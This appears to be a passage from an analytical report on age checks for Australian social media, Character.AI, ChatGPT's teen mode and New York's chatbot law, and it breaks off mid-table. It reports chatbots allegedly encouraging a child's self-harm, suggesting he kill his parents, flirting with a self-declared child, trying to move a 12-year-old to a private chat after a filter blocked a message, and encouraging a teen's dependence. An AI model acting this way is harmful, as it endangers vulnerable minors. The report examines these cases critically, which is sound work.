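At least one platform caused some children to be wrongly passed as 16 or over by inviting them to take an age check. Before the law took effect, it told users who had given an age under 16 that they could take the check if that age was wrong. Platforms said they wanted to avoid locking out people who had made a genuine mistake, but few adults give an age under 16, so most of the users invited were probably children.

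Suppose 1,000 users give their age as 14 or 15 and 950 of them are telling the truth. By the rates in the table, about 250 of those 950 children would pass a single scan. Even if all 50 older users also passed, five out of six passes would be false. When users have already said they are under 16, a face scan near the age limit is therefore weak evidence that they are older, and a platform would do better to ask them for a document or bank record.

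The survey can't show how often real scanners made mistakes. The 18.2 per cent who said a platform got their age wrong are a share of the children who kept accounts, and nobody knows how many children took a check and failed it. The 18.2 per cent figure could also rise as platforms check more people.

Most platforms used none of these methods when someone opened an account or soon afterwards. Some refused users who entered an under-age birth date but let them try again with another date within hours. Others relied on age inference that seemed to take months to flag a likely child. A few did better, either by logging out every Australian user and requiring a check before they could return, or by starting to use the age range that Apple supplies for a device.

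### Messaging, games and what parents know

The regulator also looked for displacement, and the second survey found changes in several habits and beliefs.

| Share of children or their parents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children who use messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who play online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child uses social media (among children who do) | 23.3% | 33.3% |
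| Children who think most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who think those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who say accounts are common among their child's peers | 73.4% | 60.0% |
| Parents who feel pressure to do as other parents do | 22.6% | 17.3% |

More children also used Pinterest (up from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent) and Reddit (up from 6.1 to 9.4 per cent), even though Reddit is one of the restricted platforms. How often children used AI chatbots did not change significantly.

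The law may not have caused the increase in messaging and gaming. The first survey ran into the start of the Australian summer holidays and the second took place in term time. The regulator gives this as a possible reason why children reported more homework, and it could also have affected their other activities. Girls accounted for the increase in messaging but used social media as often as before, which suggests that messaging was not replacing it. The chatbot result is also weak evidence about displacement, because most children still had access to social media and so had little reason to look for a substitute.

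The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, because parents who don't know their child uses social media are less likely to notice a problem there. Awareness fell only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may now hide their use, and some parents may assume the law has ended it. The regulator also suggests that publicity before the law made parents unusually attentive during the first survey.

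The share of children who thought most of their peers used social media fell by 11.1 percentage points, while actual use of the restricted platforms fell by only 4.4. The change in belief could eventually matter, because children have less reason to want an account if their friends don't have one, and peer pressure to join was one of the problems the law was supposed to relieve. But the change may not last if children learn that most of their friends never left.

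The government has claimed larger benefits. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* on the higher fines, it cited early research in which 30 per cent of children played more sport and 27 per cent slept better, and said that online bullying had fallen. The regulator's survey found no significant change in sport, sleep quality, self-esteem or psychological distress, and 65.4 per cent of the children said the law had not affected them. Complaints to the regulator about cyberbullying on the restricted platforms were about as common in January and February 2026 as a year earlier. These findings do not show that an enforced age limit would fail to help, because most of the children with accounts had kept them.

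Another round of the survey, due in June and July 2026, should show whether platforms improved after the regulator published its criticisms in March. The regulator does not appear to have released the results yet.

### Enforcement and the High Court

By March 2026 the regulator had sent the ten platforms 23 legally binding demands for information and opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It hoped to decide on enforcement in some of these cases by the middle of the year. No platform had paid a fine when the government announced the higher fines in June, according to The Nightly's *Sweeping changes to under-16 social media ban*. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the regulator was preparing to take all five platforms to the Federal Court (The News International, 2026, *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*).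 The regulator was still preparing the case in early November.

The law makes such cases slow. The Australian regulator must show that a company's systems as a whole fell short of reasonable steps, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Finding a child with an account is not enough, whereas a tobacco inspector can prove an offence with one sale to an under-age buyer. The 2026 changes let the regulator demand documents from platforms, and also from the app stores and age-check companies whose evidence could contradict them. These powers may matter more than the doubled maximum fine. Alcohol research suggests that penalties deter sellers when punishment is likely, and a higher maximum does not make punishment more likely. Nobody has yet paid a fine under the law.

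On 25 November, Parliament also passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm. Companies that break it face fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*).

Australia's High Court may strike down the age limit. It heard two challenges on 3 and 4 November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argues that the law breaches the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit also objects on grounds of political expression and privacy, and says it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms. The court has not yet ruled.

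Reuters reports that the government's lawyer, Stephen Lloyd, called the burden on speech "indirect and modest", partly because children can still see some content without an account. He also said the law had proven benefits. The first argument weakens the second, because children's access without an account also limits how much the law can protect them. Reddit's lawyer argued that the restriction on minors' speech was out of proportion to the benefit of keeping them off social media.

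Lloyd told the judges it was unclear whether so many children still had accounts because the technology was weak or because the platforms had failed to use it. The children's own explanations suggest that the platforms' failure to use it was the larger cause in the first three months.

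## Character.AI: shutting minors out of open-ended chat

Platforms in Australia removed children's accounts because a law required it, but Character.AI, a Californian chatbot company, set its own age gate. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, its central feature, by 25 November.

Character.AI users chat with AI characters, most of them made by other users. A character's creator writes its name, description and greeting, and a language model plays the part. The minimum age was 13, or 16 in Europe, but Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, say that the company enforced it weakly and minors could easily sign up with a false age.

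### Deaths, lawsuits and the announcement

In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide minutes after an exchange with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, was the first to sue the company. A later suit by two Texas families over children aged 11 and 17 alleges that a chatbot encouraged one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The Federal Trade Commission was also examining how the chatbots of seven companies, including Character.AI, affect children. The week Character.AI announced its ban, senators introduced a bill to prohibit AI companions for minors.

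The company said it was responding partly to questions from regulators. According to CCStartup, Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the decision. He called it "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers remained unknown. These explanations are hard to separate because the regulators and the families were asking about those same effects.

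Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. But Garcia called the plan for checking ages "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work.

### How the company decides who is a minor

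Character.AI first estimates a user's age with its own model, based on the types of character they choose, their other activity on the site and third-party data, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. The model assesses both new and existing accounts. Users it classifies as adults don't have to do anything.

If the model predicts that a user is under 18, the company immediately moves the account to the restricted version. A user who objects can send a selfie to Persona, an outside firm that estimates age from the face. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that if the selfie is inconclusive, Persona asks for an identity document, which Character.AI says it never sees.

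The system therefore depends on the model's first judgement of age, because a minor it takes for an adult never reaches the stronger checks. That judgement is difficult because many of the adults are only a little older than the minors, and a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may well like the same anime characters. In *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones cites Similarweb figures showing that 52 per cent of the website's American visitors were aged 18 to 24.

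The age gate blocks minors from open-ended chat but lets them keep their accounts. The company said minors would be able to make videos, stories and streams with its characters instead. Until the deadline, they could chat for up to two hours a day at first, and then for less. Jones reports that some of the heaviest young users got a few more weeks, with an hour of chat at a time.

### Whether minors still get in

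The ban may not have reached every country at once. On 25 November 2025, forum users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said the app worked as before, and PiunikaWeb concluded that the checks were running only in the United States. This is weak evidence, because the users may have been adults, and an adult whom the model classified correctly would have noticed no change.

Journalists and campaigners have tested the chatbots more than the age gate. Shortly before the announcement, a reporter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and it went on flirting with her. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes another test, quoted in a bankruptcy filing, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. A character who claimed to be 21 tried to move the researcher to a private chat after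 a filter blocked one of the character's messages. That test may also predate the ban. Both tests show how the characters treated someone who claimed to be a child, which helps explain why the company acted, but neither produced a violation rate.

A proper compliance check would take longer than sending a teenager into a shop. Age inference relies on users' behaviour, so testers would have to use their accounts as teenagers do for days or weeks and record when, if ever, the company restricted them. The violation rate would depend on how long the test lasted.

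Similarweb counted about 184 million visits a month to Character.AI's website before the ban, but its published age breakdown leaves out under-18s. As with pornography sites, a later fall in visits would not show how many of the missing visitors were minors.

The number of minors who had accounts is also uncertain.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Anand, October 2025 | 20 million monthly users worldwide, by the age they gave | Under 10% |
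| State attorneys general, November 2026 | 21 million American accounts | 10% (2.1 million) |
| Blake and colleagues, 2024–25 | 2,810 people who gave their age on the company's official Discord server | 75% |

Anand's figure, reported in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, relies on self-declared ages, so it misses every child who claimed to be an adult. The attorneys general's figure, reported by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, dates from a year after the ban. It doesn't show that the ban failed, because minors could keep their accounts. The members of the Discord chat forum were unusually keen users and had less reason to lie to one another about their age. The true share of minors is probably between 10 and 75 per cent, a range too wide to show whether the company found most of them.

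The court cases have not resolved whether the age check works either. Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits early in 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a complaint that the characters were designed to entice children, which concerns the product, not the age check.

### What young users did there

Blake and colleagues studied the Discord server from July 2024 to March 2025, before the ban. They counted ages and interests in 4,172 introductions and then analysed 148 posts by minors about how they used the service.

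Of the 2,110 users who said they were under 18, 59 per cent had created at least one character. Many used the characters to write fiction, and one teenager had developed a three-book plot. Others went to a favourite character for comfort after a break-up or before an exam. Some enjoyed insulting the characters or acting out crimes, which Blake and colleagues see as an extension of how teenagers already play video games. Few described a long relationship with a single companion, and only 3 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 mentioned loneliness when they introduced themselves.

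Several users also complained that adult characters made romantic or sexual advances to the under-age characters the users were playing. In a poll that members organised, 56.9 per cent of about 4,000 voters said 17 was the youngest age at which anyone should use the service unsupervised. Only 6 per cent chose 13, the official minimum in most countries.

*How do teens really use AI companions?*, by Blake, Velloso and Carter, argues that the ban stopped creative play along with the harm, and that companies should build better products for teenagers instead of excluding them. The study is good evidence that some young people lost something they valued. It can't show how many, because people who join a fan forum and post about their characters are likely to be the most creative and contented users. The claim that the characters improved users' writing also relies on what the users themselves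 said. Making videos and stories may replace some of this for teenagers who liked inventing plots, but those who wanted reassurance needed a character that answered them.

### Teenagers who wanted to stop

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), a Drexel University study, describes users with the opposite experience. The team collected posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum between January 2023 and April 2025. They searched for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", used an AI model to pick out posts by 13- to 17-year-olds, and checked the results by hand. That left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

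| What the teenagers described | Posts | Share of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with how much they used the service | 60 | 18.9% |
| Attachment to a character | 43 | 13.5% |
| Putting the service before everything else | 40 | 12.6% |
| Asking for advice on how to quit | 36 | 11% |
| Distress at changes to the service | 22 | 6.9% |
| Quitting and then going back | 15 | 4.7% |
| Trying similar sites | 6 | 1.9% |
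| Thinking about the service after quitting | 5 | 1.6% |

The percentages don't measure how common these problems are, because the search terms selected people who were worried about their use. The posts show that some teenagers wanted to stop and couldn't. One reported spending 89 hours on the service in one week. The ban may have helped those who kept deleting and reinstalling the app, if the company recognised them as minors.

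Some teenagers had cut back or left for other reasons before the ban. In 18 posts, they said they used the service less once they had new friends, a relationship or other things to do, and in 17 they said they had left because stricter filters spoiled the conversations. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that restrictions can drive teenagers away without meeting the needs that brought them. Teenagers gave coping with stress, loneliness and poor mental health as reasons for starting far more often than creativity or boredom.

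### The danger of a sudden end

Two weeks before the deadline, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that abruptly losing a chatbot could put attached teenagers at risk of self-harm or suicide. She supported the ban but said some children might feel as if their best friend had died. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that she asked California's health department to alert parents, and that the department did not answer the station's questions about it.

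There is fair evidence that such losses cause grief. Teenagers in the Drexel study described crying over deleted characters, and one feared going to sleep because an update might remove a character they loved. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a second study of Reddit posts relevant to teenagers, found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent grief or guilt.

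The evidence for a risk of suicide is much weaker. Halpern said that some suicidal behaviour had been associated with abrupt loss, and KQED's example is Setzer. His mother had taken away his phone as punishment and later interpreted his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. But he was in contact with the chatbot again minutes before he died, so we can't separate the effect of losing it from the effect of using it. The risk is still serious enough to justify a careful phase-out.

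Character.AI phased the ban in. A spokesperson told KQED that it had consulted experts on teenagers' online safety, announced the change widely and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, wanted a slower reduction and more help reaching clinicians.

The two-hour limit was an abrupt change only for the heaviest users. Blake and colleagues cite company figures that put average use at about 75 minutes a day, so a typical user might not have noticed the limit at first. The teenager who had spent 89 hours in a week, or nearly 13 a day, would have lost more than four-fifths of that time. Heavy users got their extra weeks at the end of the process, after their largest cut.

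### Where the teenagers went

Anand said the company's earlier protections, such as filtered characters and limits on romantic conversations, had already driven away much of its under-18 user base. He expected to lose more users because of the ban but couldn't predict how many would stay for the new features, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

Some of those who left may have turned to other chatbots. Only six of the Drexel posts mentioned trying similar sites, and some of those writers were disappointed because they missed a particular character. But they were reacting to filters and deleted characters on a service they could still use. Teenagers who can no longer chat there at all have more reason to look elsewhere.

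The rival companion apps Replika and Nomi officially admit only adults, so a minor would have to get past another age gate to use them. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are easier to access. Whether switching makes a teenager safer depends on how the other chatbot responds to someone in distress, which download or visit counts would not measure.

### An age gate in a bankruptcy sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The ban can't have been the main cause, because the company had been losing money for years. Computing alone cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, while total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays a report on the new chief executive's court declaration.

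On 2 December the company announced a buyer for the app, its AI models and the brand. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and the sale still needs court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer is committed to the company's safety standards.

State attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. But the draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The company adopted the gate voluntarily, so a new owner could relax it unless the court's order or a law prevents that.

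The sale has also made the company's mistakes about age more serious. 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) reports that minors' accounts and data will not pass to the buyer. That presumably protects only the users the company has identified as minors. If a 15-year-old claimed to be an adult and the model classified them as one, the buyer could receive that child's conversations along with the adults'.

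## ChatGPT: guessing age from behaviour and giving minors a restricted version

Character.AI took its main feature away from minors, but OpenAI lets them keep chatting in a restricted version of ChatGPT. Since January 2026, OpenAI has also used account activity to guess users' ages and find minors who gave a false one. It has not published how often these guesses are wrong. Press reports said that at one stage the system classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, and outside testers who posed as 13-year-olds for a week never triggered it.

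### How OpenAI guesses a user's age

Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 when signing up automatically gets the restricted version. For other accounts, OpenAI uses a form of age inference that it calls age prediction. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026), the model considers how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how they use the service over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

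The age estimate can change, so an account may move to the restricted version after months in the adult one. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. The restricted version is meant to reduce exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It has no advertisements.

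An adult can appeal by sending a live selfie or a photo of an identity document to Persona, a firm that Character.AI also uses. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and tells OpenAI the user's date of birth or estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting the age of that account. Adults who don't want to appeal can keep using the restricted version.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI expanded the restricted version and named it ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes new study tools, reminders to take breaks, and alerts to parents about possible eating disorders. OpenAI's rules for its models now also forbid romantic language with minors, encouragement of emotional dependence and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that teenagers didn't need a new account and that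 the company expected to finish the worldwide launch within two weeks. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that they can't read the conversations.

### Restriction instead of a ban

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off search engines. The company says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week to learn, find information, build skills or be productive. These categories cover most of what anyone does with a chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence of how much teenagers learn.

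Some of OpenAI's critics also prefer a separate version for teenagers to a ban. On the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky called it the right direction in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but wanted evidence that its protections worked. Both are connected with Common Sense Media, which had rated ChatGPT a high risk for teenagers in 2025.

Character.AI bans minors from open-ended chat, so an adult it mistakes for a minor loses that feature. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor loses only some kinds of content, so OpenAI can accept more of these mistakes in order to catch more minors. But minors it misses still get the full adult version, and those it catches benefit only if the restricted version is safer.

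OpenAI seems to accept this reasoning. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when the three conflict. In January it added that it uses the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information.

### Reports of missed minors and wrongly flagged adults

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI's system was "at one point" classing minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives roughly the same figure "at times". Both rely on one Wall Street Journal report about "adult mode", a planned feature that would allow erotic text conversations, so they don't confirm each other. Neither explains when or how OpenAI measured the rate. OpenAI's wellbeing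 advisers had unanimously opposed adult mode, partly because they expected minors to get in. OpenAI postponed the feature in early March.

OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, but it is unclear which standards it meant. *AI needs more than Age Inference to protect kids* (2026), by the Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, reports that a leading AI provider gave the same answer at a conference and declined to say what the standards were. The association's members would gain if chatbot companies had to buy their checks, but the association is right that chatbot companies publish no average error rates. Social media companies disclose little more. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of audits under European law, found that YouTube's auditors called its age model reasonably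 accurate without giving a method or a figure.

Even less is known about adults whom the system wrongly flags. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adults ended up in the restricted version, including subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. It suggests that a new account, late-night use or questions on subjects that interest teenagers could be the cause, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Some users objected more to the appeal than to the mistake, and one threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These complaints show that false flags happen but not how often, because adults whom the model classified correctly had no reason to complain.

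### What the error rates mean for 1,000 accounts

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors. This is roughly ChatGPT's proportion, since it has over a billion weekly users and Engadget puts the number of teenagers among them at around 100 million. With a false pass rate of 12 per cent, the model misses 12 minors and catches 88. Nobody has reported how often it wrongly flags adults, but if the rate is 5 per cent, it restricts 45 of the 900 adults. Adults then make up 45 of the restricted version's 133 users, or 34 per cent. Even a low false flag rate restricts many adults because they outnumber minors nine to one.

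OpenAI could miss fewer minors by restricting accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also restrict more adults. The table shows this trade-off in a simple model where each account gets a score for how likely its owner is to be a minor, and OpenAI restricts every account above a threshold. In the model, minors' and adults' scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the error rates in the example.

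| False flag rate | False pass rate | Minors missed, out of 100 | Adults flagged, out of 900 | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 31 | 9 | 12% |
| 2% | 22% | 22 | 18 | 19% |
| 5% | 12% | 12 | 45 | 34% |
| 10% | 6% | 6 | 90 | 49% |
| 20% | 2% | 2 | 180 | 65% |

As the false flag rate rises, the model flags more adults for each extra minor it catches. Going from 1 to 2 per cent catches nine more minors and flags nine more adults, while going from 10 to 20 per cent catches four more minors and flags 90 more adults. A company that bans the people it flags would find the bottom rows of the table hard to justify. One that only restricts them, and offers a quick appeal, could reasonably choose a false flag rate of 10 per cent.

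The example treats all minors alike, but those who give their real age don't need a prediction. Suppose 60 of the 100 minors do so. The model then has to find the other 40 among the 940 accounts with a stated adult age. At the same error rates, it catches 35 of them, misses five and still flags 45 adults, who now make up 56 per cent of flagged accounts. These 40 minors are probably harder to detect than average, because the model uses stated age as a signal and they have said they are adults. If the model missed half of them, 20 minors would have the adult version.

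Twelve per cent of 100 million teenagers is 12 million a week, but that total is right only if the 12 per cent rate applies to all of them, including those who gave their real age. OpenAI would need to publish the false pass rate for minors who claim to be adults, since the prediction matters most for them.

Appeals and later account changes create more errors. A minor in the restricted version can appeal by sending Persona a selfie, but face scans are unreliable near the age limit (Section 7). OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether Persona applies a challenge age. OpenAI also moves accounts to the adult version once it decides that the user is 18, and sometimes does so too soon. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells teenagers who were moved too soon that they can verify their age to correct the mistake, but few 16-year-olds are likely to do so.

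### Why Ofcom does not list inference as highly effective

The best evidence on age inference in practice comes from social media. Four of the services that Ofcom studied relied mainly on it to find minors after users had declared their own age. All four built their own models and could ask for stronger proof, such as a face scan or identity document, when the model's estimate was uncertain.

Ofcom asked each service how many users it was protecting as children, then compared the answer with its own estimate of how many children used the service. The figures did not always match, and some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users. Part of the gap may exist because Ofcom's estimates include children who use a service without logging in, while the services mostly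 counted accounts. Ofcom did not publish the figures or name the services, so others cannot judge how large the gaps were.

This comparison can show that a model is poor, but not that it is good. In the example above, OpenAI would report 133 restricted accounts for 100 minors. A regulator who looked only at the totals might think OpenAI had found every minor, when it had missed 12 and restricted 45 adults.

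Ofcom leaves inference off its list of methods that can be highly effective, for two reasons. The model needs time to observe a child, so it can't protect children from a service they should never enter, such as a pornography site. For services that admit children but must shield them from some content, Ofcom accepted in April 2025 that inference could work in theory, but Ofcom had too little evidence that the method did. A service may still use inference if it can show with reliable evidence that its own model is highly effective.

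Ofcom also says that a service that relies on inference, as ChatGPT does, should protect every user it has not yet determined to be an adult, even those who said they were over 18. According to the Age Verification Providers Association, most chatbots instead apply restrictions only once a user is suspected of being a minor. Britain's data protection regulator says a company may use inference to find children under 13 who slip past a robust check, but not to make up for a weak one. OpenAI's minimum age is 13, and at sign-up it only asks users how old they are.

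A chatbot has an advantage over a social network in guessing age because its users write to it at length, but their writing can mislead. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether language models could tell a 17-year-old's answer from those of a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. Claude Fable 5 labelled the teenager's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40 and its older GPT-4o in 8 of 42. The weaker models took formal, cautious phrasing as a sign of an older writer. The experiment used only one teenager's text, so it can't give a general error rate, but it suggests that articulate teenagers are easy to miss.

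*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), a paper on spotting minors from indirect hints in their conversations, recommends that companies not base high-stakes automated decisions on such a judgement alone, and that they offer human review and an appeal in uncertain cases. OpenAI's system also uses the timing and history of an account, so results based on text alone may not apply to it.

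### A week of posing as 13-year-olds

*ChatGPT for Teens* describes a test of the system in September 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research group at Common Sense Media. Testers behaved like young teenagers on several accounts with a stated age of 19. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, middle-school homework, summer camps and needing a lift from their parents, and eventually said they were 13.

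ChatGPT never moved the accounts into the restricted version or asked for proof of age, though it sometimes acknowledged the user's age in its replies. One reply began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing" (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). The Institute worries that a parent who reads such a reply will assume the protections are on.

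The test result would be very unlikely if the false pass rate were 12 per cent. At that rate, the model would miss all three accounts less than twice in 1,000 tries if its errors were independent. It may need more than a week to identify a minor, or it may have detected signs that the testers were adults. It may also do much worse with minors who claim to be adults than with minors in general. Three accounts are too few to show which explanation is right, but under any of these explanations a real 13-year-old with a false birth date would stay in the adult version for at least some time.

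The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to use the safer version when it lacks information. A stated age of 19 was apparently enough for ChatGPT to start in the adult version, and it stayed there despite a week of evidence against that age. The Institute recommends that OpenAI treat everyone as a minor until they prove otherwise, which is close to Ofcom's condition. That would restrict every adult who doesn't want to send Persona a selfie or document.

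### Shared accounts and use without logging in

OpenAI predicts the age of an account's owner, so the prediction can be wrong for anyone else who uses the account. Once a parent has verified their age, OpenAI stops making predictions for that account, and a child who borrows it gets the adult version even if the conversations are clearly a child's. One adult's check can therefore give a child permanent access, a risk Rescorla and colleagues warned about for online age checks in general. On an unverified family account, the child's chats could put the parent on the restricted version, or the parent's chats could keep the child on the adult one. OpenAI has published nothing on how often people share accounts.

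A user who isn't logged in has no stated age and no account history for the model to use. When OpenAI first allowed logged-out use in 2024, it promised to block a wider range of prompts and answers but gave no details, according to Willison, in *OpenAI*. Two of the four social media services in Ofcom's study said they apply the same limits to all logged-out users, which removes the need to guess their age. If OpenAI still has such limits, a logged-out minor would have some protection. Their parents would get no alerts, though, because alerts require linked accounts. Torney and Radesky listed the detection of logged-out teenagers among the things that nobody outside OpenAI knew.

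### Whether the restricted version is safer

The Institute also tested accounts with a stated age of 13 to 17. It ran a full set of prompts in July and early August and repeated them after ChatGPT for Teens launched, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. It rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that makers of some of the products the Institute tests help fund it.

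Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 prompts on mental health should be answered with a crisis resource, such as a helpline. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts with a stated age of 13.

| Share of replies that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
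| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent could easily be chance. The ten-point falls are less likely to be. On suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that gave a hotline fell from 88 to 77 per cent. But the Institute notes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new version may not have caused the falls. Its reviewers also judged much of the advice clinically sound, and in places better than before.

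The two rounds do not show whether a teenager is safer in the restricted version than in the adult one. The accounts in both rounds were already under OpenAI's protections for minors, so the Institute compared an older restricted version with a newer one. Testers would have to send the same prompts from adult accounts to measure what the age gate achieves. The restrictions clearly have some effect, since ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play in both rounds and adults in the restricted version complained that it avoided mature subjects. There is no comparison between the restricted and adult versions on crises, where the stakes are highest. OpenAI has started to publish its own tests of how its models respond to minors on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, but those tests also measure replies rather than what happens to teenagers.

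The rules on emotional dependence seem to have changed little. Before and after the launch, the Institute sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects from a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, and most of the replies were much the same. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times that she didn't have to stop. Testers who split three-hour sessions into separate conversations saw no reminders to take a break.

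Parental alerts also failed a direct test. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations of up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI later explained that alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked, but the Institute says some of its accounts had been linked for longer. In its wider testing, which lasted weeks, the Institute received four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour.

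## New York's chatbot law: how an age gate on AI could be enforced

OpenAI largely decides how ChatGPT's age gate works, and outsiders have tested it only on their own initiative. On 28 October 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which bars companies from offering twelve kinds of chatbot feature to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not assign anyone to look for violations.

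### Which chatbots the law covers

The bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language, in writing or by voice, and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It calls such a system a "covered AI companion", but on a plain reading the definition includes ChatGPT as well as companion apps such as Character.AI. No regulation or court ruling had settled whether it covers ChatGPT when Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reviewed the law two days after the signing.

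The law exempts chatbots that a business uses internally. It also exempts chatbots that only provide customer service, or only help with efficiency, research or technical problems, as long as they can't respond on other subjects. A bank's customer service chatbot that could also help with history homework would not be exempt.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text and ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Bot Mutiny mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead, and notes that the bill came with an approval memo. New York governors often use these memos to record changes that legislators have agreed to make later, so the date could still move.

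The first version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" when talking to minors and allowed injured users to sue for punitive damages. Legislators dropped both provisions, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

### The twelve barred features

The table paraphrases the twelve features. The second column is a rough judgement of what a tester would need to detect each one.

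| The chatbot may not | What a tester would need |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a real or fictional human, is alive or feels human emotions | One reply |
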